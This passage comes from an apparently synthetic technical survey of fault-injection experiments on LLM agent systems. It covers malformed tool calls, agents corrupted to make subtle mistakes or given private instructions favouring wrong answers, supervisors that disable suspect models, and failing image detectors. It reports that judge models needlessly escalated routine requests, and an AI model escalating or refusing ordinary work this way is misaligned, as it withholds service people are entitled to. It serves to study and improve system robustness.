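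In a test with several steps per task, the main model completed 24.4% of the runs that contained a malformed tool call. The agent could notice that the call had failed and correct it. It never recovered from endless repetition, because the test ended when the agent stopped making progress. Other faults produced fluent but wrong output, such as an incorrect number, which a combiner that checks only the format would accept.

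### The same subtask in every arrangement

System designs can be compared fairly only if they are tested with the same fault. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) does this for designs of a system that works out value-added tax on cross-border sales. The task has five parts: classifying the goods, choosing the country whose tax applies, finding the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the seller or the buyer owes the tax. A rule engine supplies the right answer to each part.

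Santos compared a single agent with four arrangements that divide the same five parts among one, two, three or five workers under a coordinating program. For each of 40 cases, the injector targeted one randomly chosen part, the same one in every arrangement and all five repetitions, so that no design could do better because the fault landed on an easier part.

In one test, the responsible worker timed out. In another, the injector replaced the worker's output with a wrong record in the correct format. Santos scored recovery separately from accuracy. In the table, "finished" means the system produced a result that passed its own validation checks, and "accurate" means the final answer was right.

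| Arrangement | Accurate, no fault | Finished after timeout | Accurate after timeout | Finished after wrong record | Accurate after wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 100% | 73.5% | 100% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 96.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 99.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 31.0% |

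After a wrong record, most of the finished results from the worker arrangements were wrong, even though the workers replaced the false record in about 78% of cases. The replacement could also be wrong, and later workers might already have used the false record. If Santos had measured only recovery, the system would have seemed to cope well with both faults.

The timeout raised the accuracy of the one-worker arrangement by 16 percentage points. It made the worker repeat all five parts, which nearly tripled the text processed. Santos suggests that using the validation checks to choose among several complete attempts works better than making one attempt. If so, the retries caused the improvement, and the designer could get the same improvement without a fault.

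The single agent's lead after a wrong record may partly reflect how the injector works. The injector changed the single agent's record after the agent had finished its whole answer, so the false information did not affect the agent's other conclusions. In the worker arrangements, the false record went to the next worker. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the worker arrangements.

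### Checking the injector

The software that injects faults can itself fail silently. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they reach the operating system. The benchmark included 32 cases with deliberately broken conditions, such as a missing policy file or a log the system could not write to. At one point, the measured fail-closed rate fell from 87.5% (28 of 32 cases) to 81.2% (26 of 32).

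The rate fell because Jing had changed how the system wrote data, which stopped one of the injected faults from taking effect. The system had not become less safe, and the rate returned to 87.5% after Jing extended the injector to cover the new method. A system that never encounters the fault has no reason to refuse, so the test can wrongly count a normal approval as a failure to fail closed.

More often, failing to inject a fault makes a system look better than it is. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs in the faulted condition (12.2%) received no fault. In 29 of them, the agent never called a tool. One agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding all 55 runs increases the drop in average score from 60% to 67%.

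Leaving out runs in which the agent never encounters the fault can introduce a different bias, because the agent's behavior affects whether that happens, and avoiding a broken tool may be the right choice. Iannillo and colleagues therefore kept these runs in their main comparison and separately reported the result without them. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of their 16,200 scheduled faults because the run ended before the fault could occur.

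An injector can also cause the wrong fault. Santos's first timeout test was meant to simulate a worker that receives a task and then times out, but the task never reached the worker, so each retry began with an empty conversation and every run failed. Santos corrected the injector and repeated the whole test.

Even when the intended fault occurs, researchers can misinterpret the agent's response. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 tests in which a tool gave an agent false information. In one kind of test, the tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation again, but it might do so only after telling the customer that the change had succeeded.

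In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. It saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of them. In the other 27, it saw the evidence only later, so its initial mistake was failing to check in time rather than ignoring evidence it already had.

### Realistic faults

Obvious faults are easy to inject, but a system that handles them perfectly could still fail to detect subtle ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of adding faults to the cloud software OpenStack, distinguishes between a change that stops a service from starting and a small defect that lets it continue with inconsistent data.

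Injected wrong outputs may also look unlike natural ones. MCP-Injector imitates an incorrect tool output by replacing about 35% of the words with random values. An outdated order record, by contrast, might contain one wrong date and otherwise be consistent. Random replacement may be easier to notice, but it also destroys more information, so it is unclear whether it makes the test too easy or too hard.

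Live systems provide natural failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points to MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses live tool servers with real rate limits and mismatched data formats. But experimenters cannot control when such failures occur, which makes paired comparisons difficult. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a compromise in which the agent makes real operating-system calls, while an injector intercepts the first call to a chosen target and controls how long the fault lasts.

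How long a fault lasts can matter as much as what the fault is. People are more likely to report persistent software problems that they can reproduce, and 91.3% of the faults in MCP-Injector's profile are permanent. The share was even higher in the experiment, where only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. This was partly because the researchers had calculated the intermittent rates for a different schedule from the one the program used. Under the actual schedule, an intermittent fault would occur on average less than once before the injector moved on.

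In this experiment, a permanent fault affected every tool from the agent's first call, so most faulted agents never received a normal tool response, and retrying or switching tools could not help. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a lasting outage of all tools, but it probably exaggerates the harm from everyday failures. Iannillo and colleagues describe the profile as a stress test.

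If one retry fixes every transient failure and no permanent one, a test in which 91% of the injected faults are permanent leaves 91 of every 100 after the retry. If only 10% of the failures in live use are permanent, 10 of every 100 remain, so the test overstates the number of lasting failures about ninefold.

### Randomness and the number of runs

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so two runs can differ even if nothing is broken. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this variation. Six models worked on 24 tasks that involved several tool calls, and the injector caused at most one fault per run. An agent counted as recovered if it left the files, bookings or other data in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

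Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so even a harmless fault would appear to prevent recovery in more than a third of runs. When a tool was missing, the recovery rate was clearly lower, at 39.9%. The effects of a single timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. This is only weak evidence that these faults are harmless, since a larger experiment might have detected smaller effects.

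Detection rates also need to be compared with runs that have no injected fault. Kraishan's agents treated a tool's response as a problem in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault. Some of the reports in that second group were justified, because the test environments produced errors of their own.

Pairing each faulted run with a fault-free run does not remove the randomness between runs. One of Zhou and colleagues' measures is the share of failures among faulted runs whose fault-free partner succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, independently in each run. A fault with no effect would then appear to make 20% of these runs fail, because that share would fail anyway. Pairing fault-free runs with each other would reveal this baseline failure rate.

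The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Let σ be the standard deviation of a system's score from one complete run of the test to the next, and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7σ² / δ² runs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs and a one-point difference takes 36.

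Many comparisons use few runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents that used the same model. With three runs per agent, the weaker agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Detecting the largest difference between any two agents would have taken about 66 runs of each.

For the retailer, the number of unsafe requests in the test matters most. To detect a change in unsafe acceptance from r₀ to r₁, each condition needs roughly

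n = 7.84[r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁)] / (r₁ − r₀)² unsafe requests.

A specialist stuck on approve raises the rate from 2.8% to 19%, and a sample of about 55 is enough to detect it. Reversing 1% of the combiner's verdicts raises the rate only to 3.7%, which takes a sample of more than 5,000 to detect.

Repeating the same few cases is a poor substitute for testing more cases. Santos ran each of the 40 tax cases five times per condition, but the 200 results covered only 40 different sales. Santos estimates that it would take about 90 cases to reliably detect the effects of interest, such as the differences in accuracy between the arrangements.

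## Experiments with one wrong agent in a group of language models

In a simple vote, a broken specialist can only cast a wrong vote. Language-model agents often read one another's messages, so a wrong agent can also persuade the others, and they can correct it. Voting theory does not predict which effect is stronger, so researchers test this by deliberately introducing a fault into one agent.

### Six systems with one faulty agent

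Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, created errors in two ways. *AutoTransform* has a language model rewrite an agent's role description so that the agent still does its job but makes hard-to-notice mistakes. *AutoInject* leaves the agent as it is and changes its messages before the other agents read them.

AutoInject has one setting for the share of the agent's messages that contain errors and another for the share of wrong lines or sentences in each of those messages. By default, every message is faulty and 20% of its lines are wrong. AutoTransform has no such settings. When the researchers used it to ask for errors in 20% of an agent's lines of code, GPT-3.5 put errors in 1.6% of them on average.

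They tested six existing systems with three structures:

| Structure | How messages travel | Systems | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way, from each agent to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder |
| Flat | Both ways, between all agents | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer |
| Hierarchical | One agent leads others, who also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or the solver |

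The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations and 80 judgments about which of two answers was better. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others were not told. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Structure | GPT-3.5: no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | GPT-4o: no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average drop |
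|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

These figures come from the final version of the paper, and earlier versions give different ones. The drops here are in points, but the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical structure's two GPT-3.5 drops as percentages of the fault-free score, 12.1% and 9.2%.

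Programming had the largest average drop, at 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one badly chosen word still gets most of its score.

One faulty agent lowered the groups' scores by more than working together had raised them. With GPT-3.5, fault-free groups averaged 52.8 and a single fault-free agent averaged 48.0, but groups with one faulty agent averaged about 43.5. These groups still did much better than a faulty agent working alone, which scored 21.7 with AutoTransform and 31.7 with AutoInject.

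### Why the hierarchical systems lost least

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the leading agent, which receives several agents' answers to the same subtask. If one answer is wrong, the leader can choose another. In a linear system, the tester receives only the faulty coder's program.

This explanation depends on there being a second answer, and not every hierarchy provides one. On the programming problems, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, MAD lost only 8.5 points. MAD has two debaters and a judge, so the judge also hears from a working debater. AgentVerse is also hierarchical but lost 23.2 points, the same as the linear MetaGPT.

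The comparison also uses few systems. Self-collaboration and SPP can only write programs, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT was the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. Anything peculiar to either system would look like an effect of structure on those tasks.

In a more controlled test on the arithmetic questions, the researchers built two groups of four agents. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, all four agents exchanged answers with one another. The group with a leader lost 6 to 8 points, and the other lost 8 to 12. Each question is worth 2 points, so the difference is one or two questions.

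Tests with other models support ranking the hierarchical systems first more strongly than they support the order of the flat and linear systems. With Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchical systems again lost least, but under AutoInject the flat systems lost 40 points and the linear ones 35. With o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, the hierarchical systems lost 18 and 4 points on arithmetic, while the linear ones lost up to 64.

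The position of the faulty agent also matters. In the main experiment, the agent that gave the final answer was never the faulty one. AutoTransform did more damage when Huang and colleagues applied it to agents that give instructions. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. In AgentVerse, arithmetic accuracy was 14% with a faulty solver and a faulty critic, but 2% with a faulty solver and a faulty planner. A hierarchy that protects against errors by its workers can therefore still be vulnerable to errors by its leaders.

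### Errors that are easy to notice

Frequent small errors did more damage than occasional large ones. With GPT-3.5, groups without a faulty agent solved 64.7% of the programming problems. When 20% of the faulty agent's messages had errors in 20% of their lines, the groups solved 60.6%. Raising the share of faulty messages to 60% lowered this to 47.5%, while raising the share of faulty lines in each of those messages to 60% lowered it only to 53.8%. Groups did slightly better with errors in 60% of the lines than in 40% (53.1%), probably because other agents notice a message full of mistakes and ask for a correction.

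Self-collaboration shows the difference between visible and silent failures most clearly. It runs its programs through a compiler, which rejects code with invalid syntax. Syntax errors lowered its score by 0.6 points, while errors in code with valid syntax lowered it by 35.3 points.

Injected errors sometimes improved the results, in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model with AutoInject and in one with AutoTransform. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD on judging answers. In one case, AutoInject added a mistake to a Fibonacci program that already contained one above it. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an obvious error can restart a debate in which the agents have begun to repeat themselves. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since the test sets were as small as 50 questions.

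### Two repairs

The researchers tried two ways to limit the damage. The *Challenger* method gives every agent, as part of its role, an instruction to question the results it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before passing it on. The table shows the share of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved.

| Repair | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
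|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

With AutoTransform, the two repairs together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. They had almost no effect on fault-free runs. Huang and colleagues tested the repairs only on programming, where a careful reader can often find a mistake in the text itself. A refund agent that reads "identity confirmed" cannot check that claim unless it can see the documents. The Inspector was also never faulty in these tests. A faulty Inspector could do more harm than any other faulty agent because it can change every message.

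### From one wrong agent to four

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) increases the number of wrong agents in a group of five from one to four. Each wrong agent receives a private instruction that favors the same wrong answer, and the others receive only the question. The experiment compares a majority vote with a method in which the agents write answers together. They take turns adding at most 100 tokens to one unfinished answer, so each agent can correct what the previous ones wrote. The system produces five answers this way and takes a vote among them.

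The table gives average accuracy over five open models and six benchmarks of mathematics and logic. Without any corrupted agents, average accuracy was 89.4%.

| Corrupted agents (of five) | Majority vote | Writing in turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 57.4% |

One corrupted agent did no measurable harm under either method, as voting theory predicts for a group of accurate voters. Accuracy fell sharply when the corrupted agents became the majority. No rule that only counts final answers, and that treats all agents and all answers alike, can avoid this. Such a rule receives the same three votes for X and two for Y whichever answer is right, so if it chooses correctly when two agents are corrupted, it must choose wrongly when three are.

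Having the agents write in turns can avoid the problem because they also see each other's reasoning. In a separate test on 32 questions with three corrupted agents, a turn by an uncorrupted agent raised the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one by 0.352 on average, while a turn by a corrupted agent lowered them by only 0.047. Over a full round, the two uncorrupted agents outweighed the three corrupted ones, with a net gain of about 0.56 (2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047).

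The corruption affected some models much more than others, which the averages don't show. Groups in which every agent was corrupted were right 63% of the time with Qwen3-30B, but only 6% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B. With three corrupted Llama agents, accuracy was 15% with majority voting and 78% when the agents wrote in turns.

With one or two corrupted agents, writing in turns did not improve accuracy on average and sometimes reduced it. These results matter most for a designer who expects one specialist to fail at a time. With two corrupted agents, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on one set of algebra questions was 81% under majority voting and 64% when the agents wrote in turns. When agents write in turns, a corrupted agent contributes to all five answers instead of controlling only one, as it does in a vote.

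Ordinary debate did worse. In the version tested, the agents answered separately, read each other's answers, revised their own and then voted. With one or two corrupted agents, debate was 5.2 points less accurate than voting without discussion, even though the agents could write twice as much text. With three or four, when most of the agents were wrong, debate was 4.0 points more accurate.

### Removing the suspect model

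A system can also exclude a model that seems to be failing. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took a group of five specialist models, each with 7 billion parameters, and added one model that gives wrong or unsafe answers. Average performance fell by 7.1% on reasoning benchmarks and 7.9% on safety benchmarks.

The loss was largest (13.8%) in systems that send each question to a single model, because no other model can correct the answer. Systems that average all the models' predictions for each next token showed no overall loss.

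The most effective remedy was an outside supervisor that scored each model's first answers and disabled the lowest-scoring models. On average, the remedies restored performance to 95.3% of the fault-free level. On CocoNot, a benchmark about when a model should decline a request, the average was 89% and the worst result was about 75%.

These percentages can't be compared with the 96.4% for the Challenger and Inspector, which is a share of the loss. In one of Yang and colleagues' systems, the CocoNot score fell from 0.568 to 0.368, and a supervisor raised it to 0.541. The supervised score was 95% of the original, but the supervisor recovered only 87% of the lost points. Some supervised groups also did better than the fault-free group without a supervisor. One system scored 64% on programming with neither a fault nor a supervisor and 88% with both, so part of the improvement did not come from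 repairing the fault.

### A medical panel with a fixed wrong specialist

Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, describe a test similar to the stuck specialist of voting theory. In their system, a language model plays five medical specialists who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and vote on a ranked list. They add a simple program that proposes wrong diagnoses in every case and always votes for itself. Each run covers 200 cases, and each new run adds another of these programs. Their appendix describes this design but gives no results.

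The voting formula still shows how much influence a wrong specialist could have. A first choice earns 3 points, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1, and the system multiplies these points by the specialist's weight. If a specialist proposes n different diagnoses with an average of e pieces of evidence for each, the basic weight is

13.5n + 5e, plus 20 if the leading diagnosis has at least two pieces of evidence.

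The system then multiplies the result by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2 that depends on the length of the specialist's text and how often it contains words such as "evidence" and "guidelines". The formula does not measure whether the specialist is usually right, so a specialist that confidently argues for many wrong diagnoses could get more weight than a cautious one that is right.

A cap limits each specialist's weight to twice the panel's median. At the cap, a wrong specialist's first choice counts as much as the first choices of two specialists with the median weight, so it can tie with two that agree but cannot outvote three.

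Whether the other agents agree on the right diagnosis depends on how independent they are. Coburn and colleagues found that giving one model different specialist roles did little to make its errors independent. The errors of two agents had a correlation of 0.69 when they shared a role and 0.65 when their roles differed.

### How a final judge treats a lone warning

In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) studied how a final judge weighs specialists that disagree. They took 600 situations from public reports on accidents and emergencies and wrote each request in four ways, with different kinds of pressure. The system has to cooperate, refuse or escalate, and each choice is right in a third of the cases.

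The researchers compared a single model with a panel of three specialists and a final judge. One specialist looks for policy violations, one looks for hidden harm, and one checks whether oversight is needed. The table shows averages over eight models, most of them small and none newer than Gemini 2.5.

| Measure | Single model | Three specialists and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.1% | 55.5% |
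| Needless escalation, as a share of cases that call for a direct decision | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Share of "cooperate" decisions that were right | 64% | 84% |

Adding specialists mostly increased escalation and slightly reduced accuracy. But the last row shows that 16% of the panel's approvals were wrong, compared with 36% of the single model's, a benefit that isn't visible in the accuracy figures. The panel could therefore be the better system for a retailer that mainly fears paying impostors, provided that it can afford the reviews.

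The judges did not treat the specialists' recommendations equally. The table shows how often five of the judges followed a recommendation made by only one specialist.

| Model | Lone "escalate" | Lone "cooperate" | Lone "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 69.8% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 56.6% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 22.7% | 0.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.4% | 5.2% | 89.6% |
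| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

Which specialist recommended escalation also mattered. Mistral and Qwen-2.5-32B escalated most often when the oversight specialist recommended it, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and Phi-4 responded most to the hidden-harm specialist. In one case, an analyst made a routine request for a librarian to find government reports on transportation security. Two specialists recommended cooperation, but the oversight specialist recommended that a higher authority decide because the topic was security, and the judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, escalated the request.

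Sheshanarayana and Magar injected no faults, but the table suggests what a stuck specialist would do. If one of Mistral's specialists always recommended escalation, the judge would probably pass most requests to a person. If it always recommended cooperation, its lone approvals would have almost no effect, but the system would lose the warnings that only that specialist would have given, which Mistral usually acts on. With Llama-3.2-3B, one specialist stuck on approval could get many requests approved over the objections of the other two.

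Many lone warnings were mistaken. When Mistral followed a lone recommendation to escalate, a direct decision would have been right 72% of the time. This helps explain why removing the oversight specialist from three of the systems reduced needless escalation in all three, most sharply for Phi-4 (from 42% to 23%), and raised accuracy in two. Removing a specialist can improve accuracy if it was giving too many false alarms.

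A plain majority vote among the specialists would have halved needless escalation, to about 15%. That figure excludes cases without a majority, which were a fifth of the total for one model. When the specialists disagreed, the judge was more accurate than a majority vote for each of the eight models tested, although the advantage was less than 5 points for four models.

### Errors that arise without injection

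Injected errors start in one agent while the rest of the group works normally. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that arise without being injected. They identified ten types of failure in records of medical agent groups, then had a language model search 14,400 cases from six systems for these failures.

| Failure | Share of cases |
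|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of checking the evidence again | 98.4% |
| An agent gives a generic answer without using its specialist knowledge | 42.7% |
| The group accepts a view because of an agent's role | 28.8% |
| An agent reports a fact or finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

The rates are approximate. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures that the auditing model had flagged and rejected 48. They also found six failures among 200 cases that the model had not flagged.

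In one case, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously settled on a wrong answer. AutoInject can imitate an agent's initial mistake quite well. Of 80 errors it added to programs, 23 involved a wrong index or range and 20 a wrong calculation, much like ordinary bugs. But its experiments assume that the other agents are sound. In the medical groups, agents often share an underlying model and rarely return to the evidence, so experiments with one faulty agent probably overestimate how well groups correct errors.

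More discussion did not solve the problem. The group deferred to an agent's role in 35% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and in 69% of third attempts. The share of decisions that overrode a correct minority rose from about 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in later ones. Some of this increase may come from selection, if cases the agents agree on early never reach a third round.

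The 5.1% figure is also a share of all cases, including those in which no minority was right. It therefore does not measure how often a group ignores a correct dissenter, which a designer would need to know.

### Which structures contain an error

A group can limit the effect of one agent's error if another agent has worked on the same question independently and the combiner sees both answers. This is consistent with the small losses of MAD and the five-agent votes, and with the large losses of linear systems and of routers that consult a single model.

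A structure's name doesn't reliably show whether it has this property. In the message experiments of Zhou and colleagues, flat groups did far better than hierarchical ones because they had a second path for the evidence. Switching to the flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching the language model fixed less than 5%. *ResMAS* (2026) finds that groups withstand random agent failures better when they have more agents and more connections. But connections can carry errors as well as corrections, and Huang and colleagues' fully connected group did slightly worse than the one with a leader.

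*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) introduced false facts into six kinds of workflow, using three models. None of the workflows protected well against an error that reached every agent. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points when the error was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared. The most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

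Most of these experiments do not show how one agent's failure affects unsafe acceptance. Huang and colleagues, "The Consensus Trap" and "From Local Errors to System Failures" measure only accuracy or similar task scores, and a wrong answer to an arithmetic question is neither an unsafe acceptance nor a wrongful rejection. Yang and colleagues include safety benchmarks but do not separate the two kinds of error. DiscernBench distinguishes wrong approvals from needless escalations but does not include a deliberately broken specialist.

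## Experiments with failing detectors and failing checkers

Safety is easier to study in detectors and checkers than in groups that answer arithmetic questions, because a detector's or checker's mistakes can be classed as unsafe acceptances or wrongful rejections. For example, a detector makes an unsafe acceptance when it passes a fake image as a photograph and a wrongful rejection when it flags a real photograph.

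### Why a failed detector must not return zero

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined a system they had built and deployed to recognize AI-generated images. Its three detectors produce five scores because one of them, AIDE, comes in three versions trained on different data. Each score runs from 0 (real) to 1 (AI-generated). A combiner made of 100 small decision trees turns the five scores into one probability.

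In the original version, a detector that could not read an image returned 0.0, the score for "certainly real", so each failure counted as a confident vote that the image was genuine. The retailer would have the same problem if its identity specialist returned a fraud score of 0 whenever it could not open a document. The detector code had also produced the combiner's training data, so the combiner had learned from false zeros.

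Another bug, in the software that runs models on the graphics chip of Apple computers, made all three versions of AIDE return "not a number", a code for an undefined result. The combiner treated these scores as missing and used only the other two, but the system presented the verdict as the consensus of all five. The same document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

These bugs led to three rules:

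1. A failed detector never returns 0.0. It returns "None", which means that there is no score.
2. An undefined or infinite score counts as a failure, and the system records it as one.
3. If every detector fails, the system gives no verdict.

Singh and colleagues list eleven bugs that corrupted verdicts in their system, Quorum, without raising an error. In nine of them, the software represented a failure as a normal-looking value. One detector, for example, numbered its two answers in the opposite order from the others, so the system read its "human-made" score as "AI-generated". The rules make some of these silent failures visible, but when one to four of the five scores are missing, the system still outputs a probability, with a warning that it is "degraded". Singh and colleagues admit that Quorum never required a minimum number of detectors to respond.

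### What the combiner did with missing scores

No detector failed on any of the 2,080 test images, so the researchers created 14 awkward files. The system handled most of them normally and correctly gave no verdict on three unreadable ones. Two oddly shaped images made only some of the detectors fail.

| Image | Missing scores | Remaining scores | Combined probability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.02 | 99.85% |
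| 4,096 by 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 99.91% |

In both cases every working detector's score favored "real", but the combiner gave the opposite answer with near certainty. This happened because of how its decision trees handle missing scores. At each branching point, a tree compares a score with a threshold. If the score is missing, the tree follows a default branch, which training normally chooses by checking which branch works better for cases with missing scores. This combiner's training data contained no such cases, so its default branches had never been tested.

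When the researchers marked all five scores as missing, the combiner returned a probability of 99.95%. When they set all five to zero, it returned 0.06%. Half of the images in the main test collection were AI-generated, so an answer based on no evidence should have been near 50%. Replacing each score with its average gave the closest result, 59.9%.

The None rule therefore replaced one error with its opposite. With zeros, the system failed open, accepting images it had not examined. With missing values, it failed closed. The designers had chosen neither behavior, and a combiner with different default branches could have reversed them.

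Singh and colleagues also deleted scores at random and tested a combiner trained on complete scores from the main collection of 2,000 face images. The table shows the combiner's accuracy.

| Share of scores deleted | Left as missing | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| 25% | 86.3% | 83.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 83.7% |

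The first two methods differ in a way that accuracy does not show. With half of the scores deleted, the average probability of AI was 76% when the deleted scores stayed missing and 21% when zeros replaced them. Most errors were probably photographs flagged as AI in the first case and fakes accepted as real in the second, but the study does not report the two kinds of error separately for this test.

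When the combiner was trained with the same share of missing scores, all three methods reached 90% to 91% accuracy, even with half of the scores missing. The combiner can learn any convention for missing scores that is used in training, including zeros. The advantage of None is then that it marks the detector as failed, so the rest of the system can retry or escalate.

Random deletion is a mild test, because real failures come in groups. All three versions of AIDE use the same code to select parts of the image, and they failed together on both odd images, which is a common-cause failure.

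The researchers' remedy is a fixed rule outside the combiner. The system gives no verdict unless at least two different detectors respond, and if some scores are missing, it averages the rest. This produces no verdict for the single pixel and a 25% probability of AI for the narrow strip. Singh and colleagues prefer such a rule to retraining because designers can only train a combiner on failures they have thought of. But the evidence for the rule is weak, because they devised it after seeing these two failures and tested it only on those two.

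The system could easily have worked without any one score if the combiner had been retrained without it. Singh and colleagues removed each score in turn, retrained the combiner, and measured the chance that a random AI-generated image gets a higher combined score than a random photograph. That chance was 99.85% with all five scores and 98.79% without the most useful one. Removing any other score lowered it by at most 0.23 percentage points.

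An oversensitive detector causes a different problem, false alarms. Nonescape, one of the three detectors, flagged 396 of the 1,000 real photographs as fake. A combiner that takes the highest score repeats all of these errors, and its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 94.7% for the deployed combiner. Nonescape also caught 988 of the 1,000 fakes, so the highest-score combiner missed at most 1.2% of them, while the deployed combiner missed 4.0%. Given its accuracy, the highest-score combiner must have flagged at least 55% of the real photographs, compared with 6.6% for the deployed combiner.

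The accuracy figures may not carry over to other images. The real and AI-generated faces had different compression settings, and the detectors may have partly picked up on that difference instead of signs of AI generation. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, neither the system nor any single score was clearly better than chance. This problem does not affect how the untrained default branches behave.

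### The same noise at two stages

In a cascade, the effect of a fault depends on the stage where it occurs. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) uses a cascade of two models to classify photographs of maize that Kenyan farmers took for crop insurance. The first model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If that probability is below 50%, the cascade labels the crop "healthy". Otherwise, a second model decides whether the cause is drought or weeds.

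The unsafe error is calling a damaged crop healthy, because the farmer then gets no payment. The researchers imitated a poor camera sensor by adding the same kind of random noise to the input of either model or both. The test set had 2,616 damaged crops and 955 healthy ones. The last column gives the F1 score for drought, which combines the share of drought cases that the second model finds with the share of its drought predictions that are right. The score covers all damaged crops, including those the first model missed.

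| Noise added to | Damaged crops missed | Healthy crops called damaged | F1 score for drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 2.2% | 55.1% | 0.893 |
| First model | 2.4% | 78.8% | 0.893 |
| Second model | 2.2% | 55.1% | 0.568 |
| Both models | 2.5% | 78.0% | 0.569 |

In an earlier run, noise at the first model raised the share of photographs the model sent onward from 85.6% to 96.8%, and the share of damaged crops it caught from 96.9% to 99.7%. In the run shown in the table, the share sent onward rose only to 92.6% and detection hardly changed. Both runs support the conclusion that this noise did not cause many more missed claims, but only the earlier run is evidence that it made the system safer.

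The first model can only stop a case or send it onward. The noise made it send more cases onward, but the second model received a clean copy of each photograph, so it could still identify the cause of the damage. When the second model received noisy photographs, it often confused drought with weeds, and no later step could correct the mistake.

Healthy crops do not get this protection. The second model can only choose between drought and weeds, so every healthy crop that reaches it gets a false diagnosis. In the earlier run, the share of healthy crops with a false diagnosis rose from 54.5% to 89.0%, and accuracy at telling healthy crops from damaged ones fell from 83% to 76%. Hagbe and colleagues describe sending more cases onward as a safe way to fail. That is reasonable if an agronomist reviews the damage diagnoses, but an insurer that paid on them automatically would pay for most healthy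 crops.

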